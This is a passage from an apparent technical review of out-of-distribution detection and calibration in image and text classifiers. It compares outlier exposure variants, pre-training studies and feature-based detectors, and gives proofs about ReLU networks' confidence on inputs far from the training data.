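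It isn't clear that AOE works for the reason Wan and colleagues give. They also tried giving each outlier a random class as its target, which contains no information about what the outlier resembles. If the classes are drawn evenly, the average loss over the draws is H(U; p), so this is a noisier version of ordinary outlier exposure. Yet on CIFAR-100 it missed 51.2% of far OOD images, compared with 54.8% for the ordinary version. Random soft targets reduced the misses to 50.2%, which is more than half of AOE's improvement. On near OOD images, both kinds of random target had an AUROC at least as high as AOE's. The far OOD results also varied by several points from run to run, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

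The mathematical argument doesn't settle the question either. Wan and colleagues prove that a finite temperature shrinks the differences between an outlier's logits less than a uniform target does. They also derive an upper limit on the gap between average in-distribution confidence and average OOD confidence, but a network's actual gap can be far below this limit. They concede that AOE helps less when the auxiliary outliers have little in common with the classes, since the softened targets are then nearly uniform.

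### Energy scores, mined outliers and generated outliers

In 2020 Liu and colleagues proposed using energy instead of confidence to separate the two kinds of input, training a network to have low energy on in-distribution inputs and high energy on auxiliary outliers, with a margin between the two. The energy of an input with logits z_1, …, z_K is −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Unlike the softmax, it depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 11, 10 and 10, but the energy is −1.55 for the first set and −11.55 for the second.

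Other methods change the outliers used in training. POEM, a mining method, searches a large pool for the auxiliary outliers closest to the boundary with the in-distribution data. MixOE blends training images with outliers, and DivOE alters outliers to make them more informative. Shen and colleagues compare all three with plain outlier exposure, again by miss rate at 95% acceptance.

| Method | CIFAR-10: misses / AUROC | ImageNet: misses / AUROC |
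|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence | 52.2% / 90.6% | 75.2% / 76.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 13.8% / 97.5% | 61.9% / 81.6% |
| Energy-based training | 18.2% / 90.9% | 66.9% / 79.9% |
| POEM (mined outliers) | 17.8% / 91.0% | 67.8% / 79.4% |
| MixOE (blended outliers) | 13.6% / 97.5% | 70.1% / 78.9% |
| DivOE (altered outliers) | 11.7% / 97.8% | 60.1% / 82.0% |

On these figures, energy-based training and mining did worse than outlier exposure, the method they were meant to improve, and DivOE did slightly better. The comparison deserves some caution because Shen and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 results for these methods from the DivOE paper, whose authors had an interest in DivOE doing well. Rankings also change between studies. MixOE matches outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 here, but in the experiments by Wan and colleagues it missed 33.8% of far OOD images, compared with 13.1% for outlier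 exposure. The two studies used different networks, auxiliary outliers and OOD test sets.

The energy score can be useful even without energy-based training. When Wan and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-100 network trained with ordinary outlier exposure, the miss rate fell from 54.8% to 50.6% on far OOD images but stayed at about 30% on near OOD images.

Two other methods, VOS and NPOS, generate artificial outliers and need no auxiliary dataset. In the same study, their results depended strongly on the kind of OOD image. On ImageNet-200, NPOS missed only 16.9% of the Textures images, while outlier exposure missed 41.8%. NPOS did worse on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, where it missed 74.3% and outlier exposure missed 64.2%. In the difficult case of a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, VOS had an AUROC of 79.1%, compared with 76.7% for outlier exposure. Real outliers from another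 dataset don't seem to be particularly helpful in that case.

Tamang and colleagues stay closer to the original method and keep confidence as the score. They observed that after outlier exposure, a CIFAR-100 classifier still had higher confidence on some OOD scenes than on some of its own test images. The original loss has no term that directly compares the two groups. They add a penalty, computed on each batch, that applies when confidence on training images doesn't exceed confidence on outliers by a sufficient margin.

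### Detection from the network's internal features

The largest reported improvement on near OOD inputs comes from RecOE, a method by Shen and colleagues that detects them using features instead of confidence. Features are the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. RecOE learns two subspaces, which are small sets of directions in feature space. One captures how the features of training images vary, and the other does the same for auxiliary outliers. To score a new input, RecOE reconstructs its features from each subspace and measures the error. The score is the error from the outlier subspace minus the error from the in-distribution subspace, so a familiar input should score high and an OOD input low. During training, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from the matching subspace and penalizes it from the other one.

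On CIFAR-10, RecOE missed 4.4% of OOD images, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure. On ImageNet, the figures were 36.3% and 61.9%. In a separate comparison on near OOD images, RecOE missed 41.2% and had an AUROC of 88.5%, while the best competing form of outlier exposure missed 63.3% and had an AUROC of 82.3%. This gain is far bigger than the one from softened targets. That comparison did not include energy-based training or POEM, so it does not show how they perform on near OOD images.

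The advantage varied across test sets. RecOE missed 7.9% of iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals but 55.1% of the Textures images. Mahalanobis++, a detector that measures distances between features and needs no auxiliary outliers, missed 5.7% of the Textures images. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the task and 800 others as auxiliary outliers, RecOE had a lower miss rate than plain outlier exposure but a worse AUROC, 80.8% compared with 85.8%. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee for OOD inputs that differ from the auxiliary outliers.

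They also tested a version that trains only the two subspaces and leaves the ImageNet classifier unchanged. It missed 46.8% of the OOD images, still fewer than outlier exposure, and its AUROC was 88.2%, compared with 76.7% for the same classifier's confidence. Detection improved by more than 11 points, but the class probabilities did not change, so the confidence attached to each answer was just as misleading as before.

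## Controlled experiments with pre-training

Outlier exposure requires auxiliary outliers and a loss that lowers the network's confidence on them, but pre-training requires neither. The network first learns a broad task, such as sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and then trains on the task of interest, which is called fine-tuning. Neither step trains the network to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so any improvement in OOD detection is a side effect.

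In 2018 it wasn't even clear that pre-training made image models more accurate. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights. Both kinds learned to locate and name objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training images. After 180,000 training steps, a typical length, a 50-layer network had an average precision of 40.3 with pre-training and 36.8 without it. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Networks without pre-training also caught up when they had only a tenth of the training images. He et al. concluded that pre-training speeds up learning but doesn't necessarily improve final accuracy.

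Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that accuracy does not capture the benefit of pre-training. In one example, they trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with pre-training and one without, to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Both networks classified about 87% of unaltered photographs correctly, but the pre-trained network classified 57.4% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 45.8% for the other. They argued that pre-training similarly improves uncertainty estimates.

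### Detection and calibration in the 2019 study

For the uncertainty experiments, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika pre-trained a 40-layer Wide Residual Network for 100 epochs on Downsampled ImageNet, which is ImageNet with images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels (64 × 64 for the Tiny ImageNet task). They then fine-tuned the whole network for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or for 20 on Tiny ImageNet. They trained the comparison networks from scratch on each task for 100 epochs. They again treated low confidence as the sign of an OOD input. The AUROCs in the table are averages over eight OOD test sets and five runs, while the calibration errors come from in-distribution test images only.

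| Task | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pre-trained | RMS calibration error, from scratch | RMS calibration error, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The largest gain, on CIFAR-100, looks much less impressive in the results for each test set.

| OOD test images | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier | Tiny ImageNet classifier |
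|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2% → 96.7% | 48.8% → 96.5% | 49.4% → 67.4% |
| Pixels of −1 or 1 | 97.5% → 97.6% | 52.3% → 98.8% | 70.7% → 75.0% |
| Blobs | 94.7% → 97.2% | 85.9% → 89.6% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Textures | 88.3% → 93.7% | 73.5% → 79.7% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| SVHN | 91.8% → 95.7% | 74.5% → 79.6% | 86.6% → 89.1% |
| Places365 | 87.4% → 91.0% | 74.1% → 74.6% | 76.8% → 74.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.7% → 93.7% | 70.5% → 70.9% | 73.2% → 71.6% |
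| Other CIFAR dataset, or other ImageNet classes | 87.1% → 90.7% | 75.5% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 71.7% |

About 86% of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from two kinds of random noise, on which the network without pre-training performed close to chance. Over the other six test sets, the average AUROC rises only from 75.7% to 78.3%. The AUROC doesn't rise on CIFAR-10 images, the near OOD test on which outlier exposure had also failed. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, the whole gain comes from Gaussian noise, and the average over the other seven test sets falls slightly. The CIFAR-10 results are the most convincing, because the AUROC rises by between 3.6 and 5.4 points on every set of real images.

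Pre-training improved calibration more evenly, at least halving the calibration error on all three tasks. Pre-training on Places365 instead of ImageNet gave almost the same error for CIFAR-10, 3.1%. Temperature scaling lowered the error of a pre-trained Tiny ImageNet network further, from 4.15% to 3.55%. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika take this as evidence that pre-training reduces a kind of overfitting that doesn't show up in accuracy.

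That is a fair answer to He and colleagues, but the practical benefit is harder to judge. Guo and colleagues had shown that temperature scaling alone can remove most of the calibration error on familiar images, and the 2019 study gives no result for a network with temperature scaling and no pre-training. The two groups of networks also differed in other ways. Those trained from scratch used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and they trained on the task for five to ten times as many epochs. Long training on a small dataset tends to push confidence above accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from the pre-trained networks' shorter fine-tuning.

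As with temperature scaling, good calibration on familiar images may not carry over to a mixture that contains OOD inputs.

### Whether the test classes are still unseen

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 153 that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika consider related to CIFAR-10, many of them dog breeds. A network pre-trained on ImageNet has therefore been trained on thousands of labeled pictures of things that later appear in the test, either as familiar classes or as outliers. This overlap could make pre-training look better than it would be on objects absent from the pre-training data.

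They checked for this by removing the 153 classes and repeating the pre-training. This lowered accuracy on adversarial images by only 1.04 percentage points. It raised the error rate by 2.1 points in tests where some CIFAR-10 classes had far fewer training images than others, and the network did slightly better than before in tests where many training labels were wrong. These tests all measure robustness, and the study reports no such check for OOD detection.

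The Tiny ImageNet experiment is the closest to a controlled test of whether the gains from pre-training depend on class overlap. All 200 of the task's classes were removed from the pre-training data. Pre-training still halved the calibration error, so that gain doesn't seem to require having seen the classes before. OOD detection hardly improved, as would be expected if its gains on other datasets depended on overlap. But Tiny ImageNet differs from the CIFAR datasets in other ways, including image size and number of classes, so the comparison is not conclusive.

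In the outlier exposure experiment, the Tiny ImageNet classifier learned to be unsure about thousands of other ImageNet classes and became much better at detecting the 800 classes left over from the standard thousand. The pre-training experiment nearly reverses this setup. The network learned to classify the 800 classes with confidence, and its AUROC on the thousands of others fell by one point.

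In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the overlap directly. They froze networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on the task, a method called linear probing. They measured AUROC on outliers that resembled the pre-training data (new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes) and on outliers that did not (low-resolution images from other collections). Some networks had learned from labels. Others had used self-supervised pre-training, which has no labels and instead trains a network, for example, to produce similar features for two altered copies of one picture. The table gives results with CIFAR-100 as the task and confidence as the score.

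| Network and pre-training | Accuracy | AUROC, iSUN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo v2) | 71.9% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| Small vision transformer, labels | 75.7% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| Small vision transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 76.5% | 78.2% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

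Familiarity from pre-training helped the networks trained with labels and badly hurt those trained without them. The DINO network was more accurate than its labeled counterpart and better at detecting iSUN images, but it was little better than chance at detecting ImageNet classes. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Training with labels gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster, so a class outside the new task tends to stay together, away from the task's classes. Self-supervised training spreads the images of a class out, and some of them land where the new final layer is confident. Miyai and colleagues report the same weakness in CLIP.

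A test class that occurs in the pre-training data is not unseen in the usual sense, and this can raise or lower the score. For networks pre-trained with labels, which the 2019 study used, it probably inflates the score. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of OOD detection for ImageNet classifiers, gives some evidence for this. Most networks did better on the 55 outlier classes that also occur in the pre-training dataset, ImageNet-21k, than on the 9 that do not. But the two groups also differ in difficulty, and nine classes are very few.

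Experiments that remove classes from pre-training have found smaller effects. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares networks pre-trained with and without the classes that the test treats as new, and finds only a marginal difference. But its task is to group images of new classes, and a network can do this well while being confident that the images belong to an old class. *OpenPatch* (2023), a study of OOD detection for 3D objects, removes every class related to the test and reports a slight drop, which it attributes mostly to the smaller pre-training set. Neither study is a substitute for repeating the CIFAR experiments without the overlapping classes.

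### Near OOD detection with large transformers

Pre-training made a much larger difference with transformers, networks in which every part of an input can directly influence every other part. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned all their layers on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The best earlier AUROC on this test was about 85%. Their best network, which combined a transformer with a ResNet, reached 92% with confidence as the score and 96% with the Mahalanobis distance.

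The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class. If f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average of those features over the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

score(x) = −min over c of ½ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot. A low score indicates an outlier.

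Fort and colleagues repeated the test with other networks. All of those in the table except DINO learned from labels in ImageNet-21k.

| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a ResNet (smaller) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, a ResNet (larger) | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
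| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

The larger BiT network was slightly more accurate than the transformer and had the same kind of pre-training, but the AUROC of its confidence was 8 points lower. Accuracy can't explain this difference, and neither can overlap between the outliers and the pre-training data, since both networks had seen the same classes. The network design evidently matters a great deal. The gap between DINO and the transformer with early stopping shows that labels help too. The study has no transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training as cleanly as the 2019 experiments do.

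An AUROC of 92% still leaves many errors. When confidence was used as the detection score, the best network had to flag 37.7% of the CIFAR-100 images to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. This is clearly better than the network with outlier exposure, which had to flag 62.1%, but it would still be a heavy burden for anyone reviewing the flagged images. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead lowered the share to 18.7%.

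Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test itself. The CIFAR-10 images that looked least like outliers included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". Others were vans from the automobile class, and CIFAR-100's bus class also contains vans. One of the researchers tried to separate the two datasets by eye and reached an AUROC of 96%.

That human result also bears on the question of unseen classes. The researcher hadn't studied the training images but already knew what a truck or a frog looks like, and Fort and colleagues compare this to the familiarity that a network gets from broad pre-training. If a deployed classifier's inputs mostly show things that its pre-training covered, the improvement in detection is not an artifact of the test. But it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect objects that were absent from the pre-training data.

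Fort and colleagues' experiment on bacteria comes closer to that situation. The classifier assigns short stretches of DNA to ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. In real samples, 60–80% of the sequences can come from unknown classes. They pre-trained a transformer by hiding 15% of the letters in unlabeled sequences and training it to fill them in. The pre-training data included bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 but none of the test outliers. Detecting outliers by confidence gave an AUROC of 73.5%, up from 65.8% with an earlier convolutional network, and the Mahalanobis distance gave 77.5%. But with the threshold set to detect 95% of outliers, confidence still gave false alarms on 85.4% of the familiar sequences, down from 89.8%.

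### Exposure to a few known outliers

Pre-training also makes outlier exposure possible with very few examples. In the few-shot version of Fort and colleagues, the pre-trained network turns each image into features, and a simple classifier trains on those features with K familiar classes and O outlier classes. The score is the total probability of the familiar classes:

p(in | x) = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K.

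The training procedure repeats the outliers many times to balance them against the far more numerous familiar images. With one image from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the AUROC for a CIFAR-100 classifier rose to 98.7%, and with ten images per class it rose to 99.5%. On the bacteria, one sequence per outlier class gave an AUROC of 84.4%, and a hundred per class gave 88.5%.

The training outliers here come from the same classes as the test outliers, so these figures are not comparable with those for ordinary outlier exposure. The few-shot experiment measures how quickly a network can learn to recognize a kind of outlier that someone has already found. Learning this way is useful for a system whose operators retrain it whenever they discover a new type of foreign input, but it gives no protection against types they have not yet found.

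CLIP can use the names of outlier classes without any outlier images. It compares a picture with written labels, so Fort and colleagues gave it the names of both the familiar and the outlier classes and again added up the probability of the familiar names. Adding the CIFAR-10 names to the CIFAR-100 names raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 69.5% to 94.7%. Vague labels did not work in place of the outlier names, and adding labels of the form "the opposite of" each class lowered the AUROC to 61.4%. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) cautions that "unknown" in this literature often refers only to unseen images, and that some methods already have the names of the classes. A comparison between CLIP-based detectors should therefore state whether each one received outlier images or outlier class names.

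### Text classifiers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found a large gap between older text classifiers and transformers. They trained each model to judge whether film reviews in the SST-2 dataset were positive, then measured its confidence on texts that aren't film reviews, such as newsgroup posts, picture captions and news sentences. The table gives false alarm rates at 95% detection, averaged over five such datasets.

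| Model | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | 85.4% | 60.4% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe word vectors | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| BERT Base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT Large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The simplest model, which only counts words, had an AUROC of 17% on newsgroup posts. It was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review.

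The amount of pre-training text doesn't explain the difference. GloVe's word vectors come from about 840 billion words and word fragments, while BERT's pre-training used about 3 billion. But only the word vectors in the older models are pre-trained, whereas all of BERT is. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT and had a slightly higher AUROC, but it gave more false alarms. On picture captions, its false alarm rate was 61%, compared with 22% for BERT Base. The study includes no transformer trained from scratch, so here too the effects of design can't be separated from those of pre-training.

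The results also clarify a problem in the earlier outlier exposure experiments, which counted IMDB film reviews as OOD for a classifier trained on SST. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues instead used IMDB to test accuracy. Recurrent networks trained on SST-2 classified 78–82% of IMDB reviews correctly, and RoBERTa 92.8%. A detector that flags these reviews as OOD would therefore mostly reject correct classifications.

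### Calibration of large pre-trained models

More pre-training data doesn't necessarily improve calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models, including BiT networks pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet and temperature scaling, the expected calibration errors were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for the smaller BiT network, and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for a larger one. Accuracy rose with more data, but calibration showed no consistent trend before or after temperature scaling.

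This result seems to contradict the 2019 study, but the two studies made different comparisons. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika fine-tuned on 50,000 to 100,000 images and compared pre-training with none. Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1.3 million images and compared pre-training sets of different sizes, the smallest of which was ImageNet itself. A plausible explanation is that pre-training improves calibration when the task has too little data to prevent overfitting, but no longer helps when the task's own dataset is large.

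Network design mattered more in their comparison. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions, were among the best calibrated models, including on blurred or pixelated test images. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but their calibration held up better on damaged ones. Calibration errors need careful reading, however, because the number of bins used in the calculation determined whether the more accurate BiT networks appeared better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones.

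Minderer and colleagues also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more to someone who, like the hospital with its scans, accepts confident answers and refers the rest. They compared two BiT networks, one with a classification error 8 percentage points lower and the other with a calibration error 0.9 points lower. For referral rates up to 70%, the more accurate network had the lower weighted total of errors and referrals at every weighting they tried.

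*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data and that their calibration error falls under distribution shift, while that of older models rises. Part of this improvement may come from two errors canceling out rather than from confidence responding to the shift. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at an average confidence of 70%. If fog lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence doesn't change, the average gap disappears. The study finds that these models move from underconfidence toward slight overconfidence as the shift gets worse, which fits this explanation.

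Pre-training does not make temperature scaling reliable under shift either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large models for satellite images, one model's calibration error on cloudy pictures was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, because the temperature had been fitted on clear pictures. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which tends to become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* instead uses unlabeled test images, adjusting the temperature of CLIP or SigLIP until its predictions on those images are about as confident as those of a model trained for the task. But the task model is somewhat overconfident under shift, so the adjusted model may be too.

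These tests all use inputs that still have a correct label, so none of them shows that a large model's confidence is low when no label is correct.

### How fine-tuning keeps or loses the gain

The same pre-trained network can be a good or a poor detector, depending on how it is trained afterward. With linear probing, the labeled networks of Miyai and colleagues had AUROCs of 74–76% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. This is about the same as the 75.5% of the 2019 network trained from scratch, and far below the 92% that Fort and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning every layer. Fort and colleagues' transformers were also larger and were pre-trained on more data, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of this gap.

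The few-shot experiments compared a frozen pre-trained transformer with one that was first fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With one known outlier per class, the AUROC was 88.7% for the frozen transformer and 98.7% for the fine-tuned one. With 100 outliers per class, the figures were 97.7% and 99.7%. Before fine-tuning, the features already separated the classes from one another, but an input's distance from those classes did not show whether it was an outlier. Fine-tuning drew each familiar class into a tighter cluster and left the outliers further away.

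When full fine-tuning takes too much compute, the choice of detector matters more. Miyai and colleagues recommend ignoring the final layer and using the frozen network's feature space to measure an input's distance to its nearest neighbors among the training images. This avoids the problem of scattered images landing in a region where the classifier's confidence is high. Replacing confidence with another score computed from the logits is less dependable. On ImageNet outliers, the energy score raised the AUROC of a labeled CIFAR-100 network from 80.0% to 90.4% but lowered that of the MoCo v2 network from 49.2% to 34.9%.

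Self-supervised models also do well when outliers are detected by distances between features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a later self-supervised model, had a false positive rate of 17.2% on closely related outlier classes, compared with 29.9% for CLIP. Both did much better than networks with ordinary ImageNet pre-training. DINOv2 still did poorly on some categories, possibly because they were rare in its pre-training data.

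Fine-tuning can also worsen calibration, and researchers have begun to design training methods that prevent this. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes one such method. It tests the method on the language model Llama3-8B by fine-tuning on easy science questions, then measuring calibration on harder ones and on questions from other datasets. It also tests image classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR images, where the method had a lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of corruption.

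## Mathematical results on confidence outside the training data

Unlike an experiment, a proof about a classifier's confidence can cover inputs that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold. The best-known proof in this field shows that an ordinary network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

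Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. The networks otherwise only multiply by weights, add constants, and take averages or maxima. The Wide Residual Networks in the earlier experiments are of this kind.

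As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are an affine function of the input, z = Vx + a. The logit of class k is then v_k · x + a_k, where v_k is row k of the matrix V. The points where a unit switches divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.

The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing factor α, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. Every region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many borders and then stays in its last region forever. In that region, the logit of class k is

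z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k.

The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class at a constant rate. Its confidence is

1 / (1 + sum over the other classes j of exp(−(z_k − z_j))).

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as the gaps grow, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose a network has two classes, and the gap between their logits starts at zero and grows by 0.2 per unit of distance. At distance 10 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. At distance 50 the gap is 10 and the confidence is over 99.99%, although the network was never trained on an example near that point.

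The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. Two identical rows would give two classes the same slope in every direction, so neither class's score could outgrow the other's. If the rows differ, the leading classes can tie only along a set of directions with zero volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for a normally trained network, and if a region violated it, the theorem would not cover the rays that end there but would still cover all others.

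Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because dividing the logits by a fixed T only divides the gap's growth rate by T, and the gap still grows without limit. With T = 2, the gap in the example grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the confidence passes 99.99% at distance 100 instead of 50. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since the confidence on these inputs is high. The energy score also fails if the winning logit rises along the ray, because the energy then falls toward minus infinity, and very low energy is taken as a sign that an input resembles the training data.

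Outlier exposure changes a ReLU network's weights but not its architecture, so the theorem still applies. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an artificial two-class problem. The confidence of a network trained with outlier exposure first falls as inputs move away from the training data, then rises again farther out.

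Rashid and colleagues also point out that networks with layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, are an exception. Layer normalization rescales each input's features to a fixed size, which bounds the logits computed from them and keeps the confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, doesn't bound the logits, because it rescales with averages from the training data. Even with bounded logits, confidence can still be high, since a modest lead for one class is enough to bring it close to 100%.

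### What the theorem means for images

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. If each value lies between 0 and 1, the 32 × 32 color image farthest from the origin is plain white, at a distance of √3072, or about 55. The theorem does not give the distance at which confidence becomes high, so the rise could happen entirely outside the range of real images.

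Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so the researchers then set every value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, that changes about 88% of the values. Each of the four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

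Valid images can therefore produce the same failure, though this is an experimental finding about these networks and does not follow from the theorem. Hein and colleagues also adversarially trained networks to be unsure around noise images. Those networks were overconfident on far fewer of the images brought back into the valid range, but they still reached 99.9% confidence when the scaling had no limit.

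### Networks that lose confidence with distance

High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits depend on the distance to each training example x_l:

z_k(x) = sum over l of w_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²).

Each training example raises or lowers the logits around it, and γ sets how quickly that effect fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

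Hein and colleagues also calculate how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights w_kl, and let A be the largest of these totals. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K when

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, the confidence is at most 11% at any distance beyond 2.64. Raising A to 1,000 increases this distance only to 3.04, because the influence of the examples fades so fast.

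Such a guarantee doesn't make a classifier useful. If γ is large, even new photographs of familiar objects may lie beyond the limit, and the network will then give low-confidence predictions for nearly every input. Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

Rashid and colleagues offer a partial solution called PreLoad, which adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class would not be enough. In a ReLU network its logit would be one more affine function, and whether it won would depend on the direction of the ray. In PreLoad, the extra logit grows faster than the others. If G(x) is the list of features just before the logits, then

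ordinary classes: z_k = w_k · G(x) + b_k
extra class: z_(K+1) = w_(K+1) · G(x)² + b_(K+1).

The formula squares each feature separately, and all the weights of the extra class must be positive. When the features grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary logits grow at most linearly, but the extra logit grows quadratically.

To extend the two-class example, suppose there is a single feature, equal to the distance d, and the constants are zero. Let the logits be 0.2d for the first class, 0 for the second and 0.01d² for the extra class. At distance 10 the logits are 2, 0 and 1, and the first class has a probability of 67%. At distance 20 the first class and the extra class are equally probable. At distance 50 their logits are 10 and 25, and the first class has a probability below one in a million.

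Rashid and colleagues prove that with this construction, the probability of an ordinary class never tends to 1, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable along almost every ray. This second proof assumes that at least one feature grows without limit. If all the features level off, the logits level off too, and confidence stays at whatever value it has reached.

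The theorem also doesn't specify the distance at which the extra class overtakes the others. If its weight in the example were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would catch up only at a distance of 2,000. PreLoad therefore still needs to be trained to assign auxiliary outliers to the extra class so that it can detect unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

### What outlier exposure estimates

Training on auxiliary outliers also affects confidence at ordinary distances from the training data. In the ideal case, where the network has unlimited training data and can represent any function, its output can be optimized separately for each input, and the effect has an exact formula.

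Let p_in(x) be the probability density of the training data at x, which measures how common inputs like x are, and let p_out(x) be the density of the auxiliary outliers. Let p(k|x) be the probability that a familiar input x belongs to class k, and q_k the network's output for that class. The contribution of x to the average loss is

−p_in(x) × (sum over k of p(k|x) log q_k) − λ p_out(x) × (sum over k of (1/K) log q_k).

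Collecting the terms for each class gives −(sum over k of c_k log q_k), where

c_k = p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K.

The outputs must add up to one. Under that constraint, the loss is smallest when each q_k is proportional to c_k, so the ideal output is

q_k = [p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)].

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove this result and write it as a weighted average. If p(in|x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)], then

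q_k = p(in|x) p(k|x) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

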